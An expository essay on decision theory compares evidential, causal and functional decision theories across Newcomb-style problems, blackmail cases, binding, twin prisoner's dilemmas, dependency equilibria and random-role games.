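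Before the first announcement, by EDT's own calculation, always betting on the Yankees is worth $14 more than following EDT. Arntzenius thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and argues that EDT violates this principle while standard CDT doesn't. Isaacs and Levinstein are less impressed, because they find it odd to have predictions about whether bets will win and odd that the argument applies only to long-run tendencies.

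*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a case called *Evidential Blackmail*, in which the loss doesn't depend on a long run. A trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the program's source code, can predict what it will do, and finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher will send a letter asking for $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the program would pay on receiving the letter. The letter explains all this.

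If the program receives the letter and pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying, although paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Before any letter arrives, the expected losses are:

- If it would pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million
- If it would refuse: 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

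So EDT beforehand would much rather the program were one that refuses. CDT recommends refusing at both times.

### CDT and sequences of choices

Meacham's example for CDT comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003). Satan cuts an apple in half, then cuts one of the halves in half, and so on forever. He will offer Eve the first piece in a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he will have offered her every piece two minutes from now. The pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to her, which adds up to 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, an outcome worth −10 to her. She thinks that whether she accepts one piece has no bearing on whether she accepts the others.

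For any particular piece, there are two possibilities:

- She is going to accept infinitely many of the other pieces. Refusing this one won't save her, so she might as well eat it.
- She is going to accept only finitely many of the others. One more is still a finite number, so she can safely eat it.

Eve is better off accepting either way, and the same reasoning applies to every piece, so she eats the whole apple. She ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, whereas refusing every piece would have given her 0. By CDT's own standard, a rule that made her stop after 100 pieces would be worth almost 1. EDT gives the same bad advice if her choices provide no evidence about one another. No stopping point is best, because stopping one piece later is always better. Meacham therefore assumes that when there is no highest value, a theory permits any option close enough to the upper limit.

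Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace such puzzles to a discontinuity at infinity. As Eve accepts more pieces the total value approaches 1, but accepting all of them is worth −9. One might therefore suspect that infinity is to blame here and CDT is fine. But Arif Ahmed has a finite example, *Newcomb Insurance*, which Schwarz (2021), in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, discusses in detail. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to one-box. After choosing, but before looking inside, she has to bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

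| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When it is time to bet, an agent who trusts the predictor will bet "right", whichever boxes she took. But whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" pays $50 more than taking both and betting "right". So if she compares whole plans after the prediction has been made, CDT ranks some other plan above each of the two she is likely to carry out.

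Schwarz replies that an agent controls only what she does now, and should treat her later acts like those of another person. Similarly, two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Schwarz concludes that some forms of CDT do recommend each step of a plan that they would advise against as a whole, and that this isn't obviously a flaw. His argument is much like Fullhart's defence of theories that are self-defeating for groups, but applied to one person at different times.

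### The timing of a switch

In Newcomb's original problem, the theory that CDT recommends adopting depends on when the agent chooses a theory. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that, at 7am, becomes able to rewrite its decision procedure. At 9am, a predictor will use a scan of the agent to decide how to fill the boxes.

Suppose the predictor makes the scan at 8am. Switching at 7am then affects what the scan shows, so CDT advises becoming a one-boxer.

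Now suppose the predictor made the scan at 6am. Nothing the agent does at 7am can affect the scan, so CDT advises remaining a two-boxer, even if the scan shows exactly how the agent will rewrite itself.

Whether CDT advises switching therefore depends on whether the switch can influence the information the predictor uses. A switch made before the prediction, and even before the scan, comes too late if the predictor scans an older backup of the agent. If the predictor uses the agent's DNA, CDT never advises anyone already born to become a one-boxer for that prediction.

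CDT can also lead an agent to pay for a commitment and then pay to undo it. Before the predictor arrives, the agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand nearby and threaten to shoot him if he takes both boxes. Once the prediction is fixed, he would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, even if he believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left the opaque box empty.

Soares and Fallenstein say that a follower of CDT who can rewrite itself at time t to follow any theory will choose to act, from then on, in whatever way a causal calculation made at t would have ranked highest. Writers on the subject call this theory "Son-of-CDT". An agent that follows it takes one box if the prediction is based on the agent as it was after the switch, and both boxes if the prediction is based only on the agent as it was before. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that if this agent builds further agents,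 they will all keep using t, not the time they were built. This result assumes that the agent expects other people to respond only to what it does. If it expected someone to reward agents for choosing options in alphabetical order, CDT might advise adopting that rule instead.

The successor theory does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after the switch, but it can still lose a lot of money in those that began earlier. In Soares and Fallenstein's *Retro Blackmail*, a researcher has a copy of a program's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. The program can modify itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides. If it were the kind of program that would now commit itself to refusing, the researcher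 could work this out from the original code and would not release the virus.

But CDT treats the researcher's prediction as fixed, because it comes from a copy of the code that the program can no longer influence. If the researcher is going to release the virus anyway, a program that pays loses $100 million and one that refuses loses $150 million, so CDT advises against the modification. A program certain that the blackmail is coming would even pay $49 million to avoid being modified. Any successor that CDT chose after the program was first written would also give in.

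Critics find the date in this theory arbitrary. Arbital says that the successor treats the moment of its creation as having "magical significance". Yudkowsky compares it to a theory of evidence that is sensible except that it tells us to believe everything Fred from accounting says. Scans made at 6:59 and 7:01, just before and just after the successor's creation, might be equally informative about what the agent will do at 9am, but the successor takes both boxes if the scan was made at 6:59 and only one if it was made at 7:01.

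A causal decision theorist can reply that the date isn't arbitrary, since it separates what the agent could influence when it switched from what it couldn't. Locking my door makes sense as protection against a burglary tonight, but not against one last night. This is a reasonable defence of the successor as a precaution. It would be stranger to claim that the successor is the correct theory of rational choice, because two agents with the same beliefs, aims and options would then have to act differently only because they had rewritten themselves at different times.

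EDT's advice about switching depends on when the agent gets her information, not on when the predictor gets its information, as CDT's does. If she hasn't seen what is in the boxes, being a one-boxer is evidence that the first box is full, so EDT advises becoming one. This holds even if the predictor made its prediction before she was born and the switch can't influence it. Once she has seen inside, being a one-boxer no longer gives her evidence about what is in the box, and EDT no longer advises the switch.

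### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues think Eve's problem in Satan's Apple is that she can't *bind* herself, meaning that she can't irrevocably commit now to a later course of action. In their words, "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". They don't think the case shows anything wrong with standard decision theory. Meacham turns this into the *Binding Principle*: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

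To bind herself in this sense, Eve needs an extra option, such as signing up now for exactly 100 pieces. Willpower wouldn't be enough, because someone who always follows CDT can't carry out a plan that CDT forbids at a later step.

If we accept the principle, the failures in Meacham's main examples no longer count against either theory. Eve can bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces. A follower of EDT can bind herself to take one box before she sees what is in it, and to bet on the Yankees before the predictor speaks. Both theories recommend doing so, and if these options are available, following either theory does as well as following any rival, by that theory's own standard.

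Meacham thinks we should reject the principle, and he compares it to an older reply to *Death in Damascus*, a case also from Gibbard and Harper. A man knows that Death will be waiting for him in Damascus or Aleppo, whichever Death has predicted he will choose. As soon as he decides on one city, CDT favours the other. Some philosophers replied that the problem goes away if the man can let a chance device choose for him. If Death can't predict the device, a fair coin gives him a 50% chance of survival.

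But a man with such a coin is in a different and much better situation. The man without one still needs advice, and it doesn't help him that CDT would have advised him well if he had owned a coin. Meacham says the same about binding. It would be very useful to Eve, but so would omniscience, and we don't excuse a theory's bad advice just because it would have been harmless to someone omniscient.

Meacham accepts the weaker principle that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if *no* theory could avoid that result without binding. This doesn't help CDT or EDT, because some theories do avoid these results without binding. One is his own *cohesive decision theory*, which tells the agent to do what she would initially have wanted to bind herself to do.

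Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts Meacham's comparison but draws the opposite lesson. He thinks ideally rational agents do need to be able to randomise, and he is "somewhat sympathetic" to the idea that they need to be able to bind themselves too. He also points out that someone who has bound herself to one-boxing doesn't *decide* to take one box when the time comes, but carries out the plan like an automaton. So he thinks a rational agent might end up one-boxing but can't rationally decide to.

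I think Meacham is right about the principle. The question was what a theory recommends to the agents it applies to, and most of them can't bind themselves. But his argument still allows a causal decision theorist to say that some situations are bad for rational people, just as some are bad for honest people.

### Are richer agents more rational?

The Binding Principle also affects the oldest argument for one-boxing, which Lewis named "Why ain'cha rich?". Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price:

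1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT is committed to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Gibbard and Harper, by contrast, argue that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and rewards those they expect to act irrationally, irrational people will get rich. James Joyce adds that a two-boxer can admit to wishing she were a one-boxer without thinking that the one-boxer chose well, because she is wishing for the one-boxer's options.

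Meacham thinks this reply shows that CDT is consistent, but he doesn't expect it to persuade anyone who favours EDT. They will say that it is not irrational to choose an option that reliably brings a large reward, even one paid in advance. Yudkowsky adds that Newcomb's predictor isn't prejudiced against any theory, because it fills the box for anyone who will take only one box, whatever their reason. By contrast, someone who hit followers of CDT on the head whatever they chose would give us no evidence about CDT's merits.

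Another way to resist the argument is to find cases where followers of EDT end up poorer, which was the original purpose of the transparent boxes and the ten games. In the transparent case, EDT's followers get $1,000 while stubborn one-boxers get a million, and in the ten games they finish $14 behind followers of CDT. Under the Binding Principle, neither case counts against EDT, because its followers would have bound themselves. But the argument against CDT remains, because if the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born, she can't influence it by binding herself, and CDT still leaves her with $1,000. So the Binding Principle, which was meant to protect standard decision theory in general, favours EDT in this dispute.

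But CDT does recommend itself in that last case. The agent can't influence the prediction at any point in her life, so two-boxing is always the better policy by CDT's standard. A theory can therefore make its followers poorer than other people without recommending that they switch.

Weatherson has a newer case in which EDT predictably does worse. A fair coin lands, and only the player, Chooser, sees the result. Chooser then announces "Up" or "Down", and a Demon guesses how the coin landed. The Demon wants to guess correctly, and it has already predicted, with near-perfect accuracy, what Chooser would announce after heads and after tails. Chooser's payoffs are:

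| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, Chooser should obviously say "Up", and the Demon knows this. What Chooser should say after tails is less obvious. If the Demon expected "Up" in both cases, the announcement tells it nothing and it guesses at random. It also guesses at random if Chooser surprises it by saying "Down". If it expected "Down" after tails, it takes "Up" to mean heads and "Down" to mean tails. So after tails the expected payoffs are:

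| | Demon expected Up | Demon expected Down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say Up | 34 | 40 |
| Say Down | 22 | 44 |

Since the Demon almost always predicts correctly, EDT compares 34 with 44 and recommends "Down". A follower of EDT therefore gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Causal decision theorists disagree about choices like this, where the better option depends on what the Demon expected. Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory compares the sums of the rows, 34 + 40 = 74 for "Up" and 22 + 44 = 66 for "Down", and recommends "Up". Its followers say "Up" every time, so the Demon always has to guess at random, and they average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

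Before the coin toss, EDT would rank Gallow's theory above itself, 127 to 42. Saying "Up" after tails is useful because it makes "Up" uninformative after heads, when Chooser might win 400. But once the coin has landed tails, EDT gives no weight to what would have happened after heads.

Weatherson doesn't think this refutes EDT. Replacing the 400 with another positive number changes neither theory's advice, but if the number is below 60, followers of EDT come out richer. So which theory's followers end up richer depends on a payoff after heads, although the theories only disagree about what to do after tails. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently appeal to wealth, since they also think an agent should ignore possibilities she has ruled out.

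Ian Wells had earlier devised a two-stage case in which EDT does worse than every version of CDT. Ahmed called the comparison unfair because the two kinds of agent have different evidence about what they will do later, and Isaacs and Levinstein agree. Weatherson replies that the original argument has the same defect, because one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in the opaque box. His own case avoids the problem because every Chooser has the same evidence after tails, whichever theory they follow.

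Isaacs and Levinstein turn the argument about wealth against EDT in another way. In their case, John's captors will torture him if a fair coin landed tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light that has a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will always make the same choice. In a version that avoids some disputes about how John should update, his confidence that he will be tortured is 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. It is lower if he pays because he might then be looking at a light he has already rigged. EDT therefore recommends paying, although payers are tortured as often as non-payers. Because John loses his memory, the case doesn't meet Meacham's conditions for a fair test of self-recommendation,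 but it shows that EDT can recommend spending money for no benefit.

Finally, Schwarz doubts that one-boxers are richer in general. In his *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but people who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. With perfect predictors, one-boxers do better overall only if the original problem makes up more than about 50.03% of the cases they face. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that people reward trustworthiness all the time, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money or pleasure, but real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other.

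## Symmetric games against an exact copy

Two exact copies in a twin prisoner's dilemma have the same information and the same options, so they make the same move. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1, but the players know this won't happen. Decision theories disagree about whether these last two payoffs should still affect the choice.

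### What each theory chooses and earns

CDT holds the copy's move fixed, because nothing the player does can influence it. Let p be the player's credence that the copy will cooperate. Then the two options are worth:

- Cooperate: p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1
- Defect: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating whatever p is, so both copies defect and each gets 0. A player who can foresee this outcome will have p = 0 by the time she acts, so she correctly expects to get 0. CDT recommends defecting because, by its calculation, cooperating would get her −1.

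EDT uses probabilities conditional on the player's own move. If she cooperates, the copy certainly cooperates too, so cooperating is worth 1. If she defects, so does the copy, and defecting is worth 0. So EDT players cooperate and get 1 each.

FDT gives the same answer for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the players to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine one showing something else while the other stays the same. A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced "cooperate". Since the copy runs the same procedure, both would cooperate and get 1 each.

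EDT and FDT can disagree when the players' choices are correlated for some reason other than similar reasoning. For example, two sisters might reason quite differently but share a gene that tends to make them both generous or both mean. EDT takes this correlation into account, while FDT ignores it and recommends defecting.

### Dominance against matching

The argument for defecting is that the copy will either cooperate or defect, and in either case the player does better by defecting. Lewis argued that a prisoner's choice doesn't affect whether his partner betrays him, so the prisoner may as well take the extra money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory states the underlying principle that a good decision should aim to produce good outcomes, not just evidence of them.

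The argument for cooperating is that only two outcomes can occur, and mutual cooperation is the better one. Leslie (1991), in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, defends it with a story about a man in a symmetrical, deterministic universe who meets a double that makes every movement he makes. The man can't cause his double to throw a stone, but he can ensure that the double throws one by throwing one himself. Leslie calls this "quasi-causation" and thinks it is just as good as causation for getting things done.

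Leslie also tries to show where the dominance argument goes wrong, by replacing the copy with an actor who watches the player and nearly always succeeds in imitating her. Her move now causally influences his, and everyone agrees that she should cooperate. Yet the payoff table hasn't changed, and defecting still gives her 1 more in each column, so the table alone can't justify defecting. The argument also requires the other player's move to be independent of hers, and Leslie says that the moves of two copies are not independent in the way that matters.

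A causal decision theorist can accept what Leslie says about the actor. The player should cooperate with the actor because doing so would cause him to cooperate, whereas cooperating with a copy would not cause the copy to cooperate. Leslie himself says that quasi-causation is reciprocal, so the copy quasi-causes the player's move just as much as she quasi-causes the copy's. This makes it hard to see quasi-causation as a power she has over the copy.

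The disagreement is easiest to see after both copies have defected, when one of them wonders what would have happened if she had cooperated. Leslie says the other copy would have cooperated too, giving her 1, while Lewis says it would still have defected, giving her −1. If the copies are deterministic programs, both answers require imagining something impossible, since these programs were always going to defect on these inputs. Leslie imagines both programs acting differently, whereas Lewis keeps the program as it is and imagines only one copy departing from it.

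The claim that only matching outcomes can occur proves less than it seems to, because if the programs are going to defect, mutual cooperation can't occur either. The cooperator's best reply is that a player who is still deciding doesn't know what her program will do, but does know that the copy's program will do the same. When she compares her options, she should therefore vary what her program does and hold fixed that the copy's program matches it. The causal decision theorist will answer that a choice should be judged by the difference it makes, and that her choice makes no difference to the copy's move. Facts about the payoffs won't settle this disagreement.

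Cooperators can also point out that they end up richer, with 1 each instead of 0. The two-boxer's usual reply in Newcomb's problem applies here too. Cooperators had better options, since they were choosing between 1 and 2, while defectors were choosing between −1 and 0. But the complaint that somebody is rewarding irrationality is harder to make here, because no predictor hands out prizes. A cooperator has better options only because her partner is just like her and so cooperates too.

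### Adoption before and after the copying

Now suppose that an agent who is about to be copied can choose which decision theory to follow, and that the copy will inherit it. Her choice will then cause both players' behaviour, so CDT assigns a value of 1 to adopting a theory that cooperates with copies and 0 to adopting one that defects. Both players get the same payoff, so it doesn't matter which one she thinks of as her future self. CDT therefore recommends that she abandon CDT for a theory that cooperates with copies.

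As with Eve and the apple, a plan to cooperate isn't enough, because two copies who still follow CDT will abandon the plan once the copying is over.

CDT's advice changes once the program has been copied. Soares and Fallenstein consider a programmer who can alter one of the two programs after the copying but before they play. They agree with CDT that the programmer should make this program defect, since the other program will stay as it is. If the other program cooperates, the altered one gets 2 instead of 1. But they think someone writing a program that will play against an exact copy of itself shouldn't make it follow CDT.

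*Both* copies might also get the chance to adopt a new theory after the copying. If they use CDT, each reasons that its choice has no influence on what the other adopts, so it expects a payoff 1 higher from a theory that defects than from one that cooperates. Both copies therefore keep CDT and get 0. EDT recommends cooperating at either time, because adopting a cooperative theory is evidence that the copy is adopting one too. FDT recommends the same, because a single procedure determines what both copies adopt.

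| Current theory | Advice before copying | Advice after copying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Adopt a theory that cooperates (1 each) | Adopt a theory that defects (0 each) |
| EDT | Adopt a theory that cooperates (1 each) | Adopt a theory that cooperates (1 each) |
| FDT | Adopt a theory that cooperates (1 each) | Adopt a theory that cooperates (1 each) |

In this game, then, CDT is self-undermining before the copying and self-recommending after it, while EDT and FDT are self-recommending at both times.

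The right-hand column assumes that both copies get the same offer. If only one does, their inputs differ and they might not act alike. EDT's advice then depends on how much evidence the agent's response to the offer gives about what the other copy will do. If it gives none, the other copy is just as likely to cooperate whatever the agent does, and EDT recommends defecting for the same reason as CDT.

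The time of copying matters here just as the time of the scan does in Newcomb's problem. The successor that CDT recommends will cooperate with copies made after the agent adopts it, but will defect against a copy made the day before, even if that copy has since adopted the same successor.

### Copies that match only some of the time

Real agents rarely meet exact copies of themselves. Let m be the probability that the other player makes the same move, and suppose for now that m is the same whichever move the player makes. EDT then values the options as follows:

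- Cooperate: m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1
- Defect: m × 0 + (1 − m) × 2 = 2 − 2m

Cooperating is better if 2m − 1 > 2 − 2m, or m > 3/4. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold. In general, the threshold is (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)). A similar threshold appears when types of player compete in a population and tend to meet their own type. CDT recommends defecting whatever m is.

Soares and Fallenstein think it is prudent to cooperate with a player who matches one's move 90% of the time. With the payoffs used here, cooperating would be worth 0.8 and defecting 0.2. Leslie would cooperate with a computer replica that is right 92% of the time. In his version, mutual cooperation earns a million minutes of freedom and mutual defection earns a thousand, so he would cooperate even with a replica that is right only 51% of the time.

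The calculation is easy once we have m, but m is hard to know. How often two players match can be a badly misleading estimate of it. Suppose two unrelated people each cooperate 5% of the time, independently. They match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of games, almost always because both defect. Yet if one of them cooperates, the probability that the other does too is still only 5%.

EDT uses the probability that the two choices match if the player cooperates and the probability that they match if she defects. With these payoffs, it recommends cooperating if the average of the two probabilities is above 3/4. For the two unrelated people, the average is (0.05 + 0.95)/2 = 0.5, so EDT recommends defecting.

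Players who always defect never find out what would happen if they cooperated. Suppose two near-copies each believe their moves are unrelated, so both defect. They only ever see mutual defection, which is also what they would see if their moves were perfectly correlated. Their belief could be quite wrong, and nothing in the game would correct it.

A related problem affects even exact copies that follow EDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad option and would take the best one only if it were hit by cosmic rays. Suppose that a player in the twin prisoner's dilemma is almost certain she will defect, and believes she would cooperate only if a cosmic ray hit her circuits. Cooperating would then be evidence that a ray had hit her, and the copy, which no ray has hit, would probably defect. EDT therefore recommends defecting, as she expected. If she is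 completely certain that she will defect, the probability of the copy's move given that she cooperates is undefined, because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

It is also unclear which similarities matter. Two people with the same education and temperament may agree about nearly everything but disagree about whether being alike is a reason to cooperate, which is the question that decides their moves. Leslie says it makes no difference whether a replica is wrong 8% of the time because of an unreliable power supply or because it is a crude model. This may be true once we know the figure, but the crude model's error rate is harder to measure. An engineer can test a power supply without knowing anything about the game, while a crude model might be right about most choices and wrong about unusual ones like this.

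FDT also has the difficulty of distinguishing correlations that come from running the same procedure from correlations that don't. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that random errors in a calculator weaken its connection with another calculator but don't remove it. If two players run the same procedure and their choices differ only because of such errors, FDT can use the same threshold as EDT. But two people who are merely similar don't run exactly the same procedure, and it isn't obvious how much of their reasoning must match for FDT to treat their choices as one.

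### Spohn's dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' moves are independent. Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) proposed an alternative that allows the players to believe that their moves are correlated. A *dependency equilibrium* is a joint probability distribution over both players' moves in which every move with positive probability maximizes that player's expected payoff *conditional on making it*. (To avoid dividing by zero, Spohn gives every move a small positive probability and then lets some of these probabilities shrink towards zero.) The players are in effect following EDT, with beliefs that are consistent with each other.

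In the prisoner's dilemma with the present payoffs, there is one such equilibrium for every number x from 0 to 1:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Defect | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Each player cooperates with probability x and expects x from either move. If x = 1/2, the players match with probability 3/4, the threshold at which EDT is indifferent. They both cooperate if x = 1 and both defect if x = 0.

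Kidambi, Neuhaus and Portakal (2025), in *Elliptic curves in game theory*, proved that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium in every prisoner's dilemma, and that infinitely many dependency equilibria are better for both players than mutual defection. They also proved that every Nash equilibrium of a game with two players and two moves is a dependency equilibrium, so mutual defection is one too. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the concept to games in which players have private information. In those games, any outcome that is better than an ordinary equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium.

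These results show that cooperation is consistent with EDT, but not that two players will have the beliefs that lead to it. Spohn criticises the simple argument from matching on similar grounds. He agrees with its conclusion but finds the argument "too quick", because two players who both defect also act alike. His own equilibrium concept also permits mutual defection, though he can say that mutual cooperation is the best equilibrium for both players.

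Spohn set the idea aside for many years because it seemed to require a causal loop, in which each player's move depends on the other's. His answer is that a common cause can correlate the moves without a loop, by shaping both players' beliefs and desires. But he also says that the players are free to break this connection, and that they defect if they do. A follower of CDT will want to know why she shouldn't break it.

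### Copies that can randomise

So far the players have chosen either to cooperate or to defect. Suppose instead that each can choose a probability c of cooperating and leave the rest to a chance device. Exact copies choose the same c, but if their devices are independent they may still make different moves. Each player's expected payoff is

c² × R + c(1 − c) × (S + T) + (1 − c)² × P

With the usual payoffs, this comes to c² + c(1 − c) = c. The copies do best with c = 1, so they have no reason to randomise.

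The result is different if the temptation is larger. Let T = 4 and leave the other payoffs at R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. The expected payoff is now c² + 3c(1 − c) = 3c − 2c², which is highest at c = 3/4:

- Certain cooperation: 3 × 1 − 2 × 1² = 1
- Cooperation with probability 3/4: 3 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.75² = 1.125

Any c between 1/2 and 1 is better for both players than certain cooperation. They sometimes both defect and get nothing, but they more often make different moves, which gives each an average of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma calls a game "pure" if no such mixture is better for both players than certain cooperation. A symmetric game is pure if R is at least (T + S)/2. Here R is 1 and (T + S)/2 is 1.5, so the game is not pure.

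If the player chooses c, EDT and FDT recommend c = 3/4. Before the copying, CDT also recommends 3/4, as a rule for both copies. After the copying, CDT treats the other player's c as fixed and recommends defecting with certainty.

A follower of EDT will still obey the device after seeing its result, provided that she expects a copy with the other result to obey as well. Suppose her device shows "cooperate". There is a 3/4 chance that the copy's device shows the same, in which case the copy will respond as she does. If she obeys, she expects 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5. If she defects, she expects 0, because a copy with the same result also defects and a copy with the other result was going to defect anyway. If her device shows "defect", she expects 0.75 × 4 = 3 from obeying and only 1 from cooperating.

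The copies' randomizing devices have to be independent. If the copies are computer programs whose random-number generators start from the same seed, they will get the same result every time. If they cooperate with probability 3/4, they will both cooperate three quarters of the time and both defect otherwise, which gives each an average of only 0.75.

### Matching and mismatching pennies

In the first of two penny games, two players each choose heads or tails. Each gets 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Exact copies are certain to win this game. A player can choose heads for an arbitrary reason, such as that it comes before tails in the alphabet, because its copy will have the same reason.

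In the second game, the players win only if they choose *different* sides. Exact copies who choose without randomizing always lose. They do best by tossing independent coins. If each chooses heads with probability h, they win with probability 2h(1 − h), which is never more than 1/2. If their coins always land the same way, they can't win.

But these are the same game with different labels. If we swap "heads" and "tails" for one player in the second game, we get the first. In standard game theory, this swap changes nothing important, because each equilibrium of one game corresponds to an equilibrium of the other with the same payoffs. For copies, relabeling the first game this way turns a certain win into at most a 50% chance of winning.

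Suppose two exact copies want to mismatch, with one choosing heads and the other tails. Each has an identical-looking form with a box marked 1 and a box marked 2, so they always tick the box with the same number. They cannot succeed if box 1 means heads on both forms, but they are certain to win if, unknown to them, it means heads on one form and tails on the other.

Reasoning from symmetry therefore depends on more than the payoffs. Exact copies give the same output for the same input, but whether two outputs count as the same depends on how the options appear to the players. Some advocates of superrationality hoped it would lead all rational players to the best outcome in any symmetric game. The second penny game is a counterexample, even though its players are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

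One reply is that this isn't paradoxical. Computer scientists who study networks of identical machines already treat reaching agreement and breaking symmetry as different problems. Identical machines that can't communicate can easily agree on a default, but to do different things they need some difference between them or some independent randomness. On this view, the omission is in standard game theory, whose usual description of a game doesn't include what the players can use to coordinate.

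It also gives no reason to prefer one decision theory to another. Before the copying, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend tossing an independent fair coin in the second game, and no theory could do better with the same inputs.

The problem with labels is less serious in the prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs distinguish the options. Suppose one copy has a red button for cooperating and a blue one for defecting, and the other has the colours reversed. Both can still recognise cooperation by its payoffs, whereas the payoffs in a penny game don't distinguish heads from tails. But the copies' inputs are no longer identical, so being exact copies doesn't guarantee that they will act alike. The argument for cooperating also needs the assumption that the colours don't affect whether they cooperate.

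A difference between the players' inputs can also help them. If one copy in the second penny game sees a 1 on its door and the other sees a 2, both can follow the rule "heads in room 1, tails in room 2" and win every time.

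## Games in which a coin assigns the roles

Exact copies are certain to act alike only if they receive the same inputs, and a coin toss is a simple way to give them different ones. In a *random-role game*, a fair coin toss assigns one copy to role A and the other to role B. Each copy then learns its role and acts. As before, each cares only about its own payoff. The roles may differ in their options or payoffs, or only in name.

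A policy for such a game is a pair (a, b), meaning "do a in role A and b in role B". A copy can choose a policy before the toss, but its theory may recommend a different action once the copy knows its role.

### What a policy is worth before the toss

Write u_A(a, b) for the payoff in role A when the player in role A does a and the player in role B does b, and u_B(a, b) for the payoff in role B. Suppose one copy follows the policy (a, b) and the other follows (a′, b′). Half the time the first copy lands in role A, does a and meets b′. Otherwise it lands in role B, does b and meets a′. Its value before roles is therefore

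½ × u_A(a, b′) + ½ × u_B(a′, b)

If both copies follow the same policy, then a′ = a and b′ = b, and the value is

½ × [u_A(a, b) + u_B(a, b)]

Each copy has an even chance of getting either role, so its expected payoff before the toss is half the sum of the two roles' payoffs. Copies who choose a shared policy before the toss should therefore pick the one with the largest total payoff, even though neither cares about the other.

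Laslier (2021), in *Universalization and altruism*, constructs this two-stage game from any two-player game and connects it to the work of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi argued that someone choosing impartially between social arrangements would imagine having an equal chance of occupying each position in them, and would therefore maximise average utility. The copies actually face the lottery that people have to imagine. They also avoid a standard objection to Harsanyi, that we can't compare one person's utility with another's, because before the toss both payoffs are possible payoffs of the same copy. Laslier points out that Harsanyi's choosers settle on a moral code together, whereas the players in the random-role game choose separately.

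The same structure occurs in biology. Animals of one species carry genes for how to behave in every role, including roles they will never occupy. In Laslier's example, a man's genotype encodes how he would behave if he were a woman. Reinhard Selten noticed in 1980 that the conditions for equilibrium are stricter for a conflict within one species than for the same conflict between two species.

After the copying, each CDT copy holds the other's policy (a′, b′) fixed, so it doesn't maximise the total. In the first formula, a appears only in the first term and b only in the second, so each copy picks the best reply to b′ for role A and the best reply to a′ for role B. If both copies do this and predict each other correctly, they reach a Nash equilibrium of the role-symmetrised game, which includes the coin toss. Because they share one policy, a and b also form a Nash equilibrium of the original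 game without the toss. The coin toss therefore gives CDT copies no new reason to cooperate.

### A game in which only one role can give

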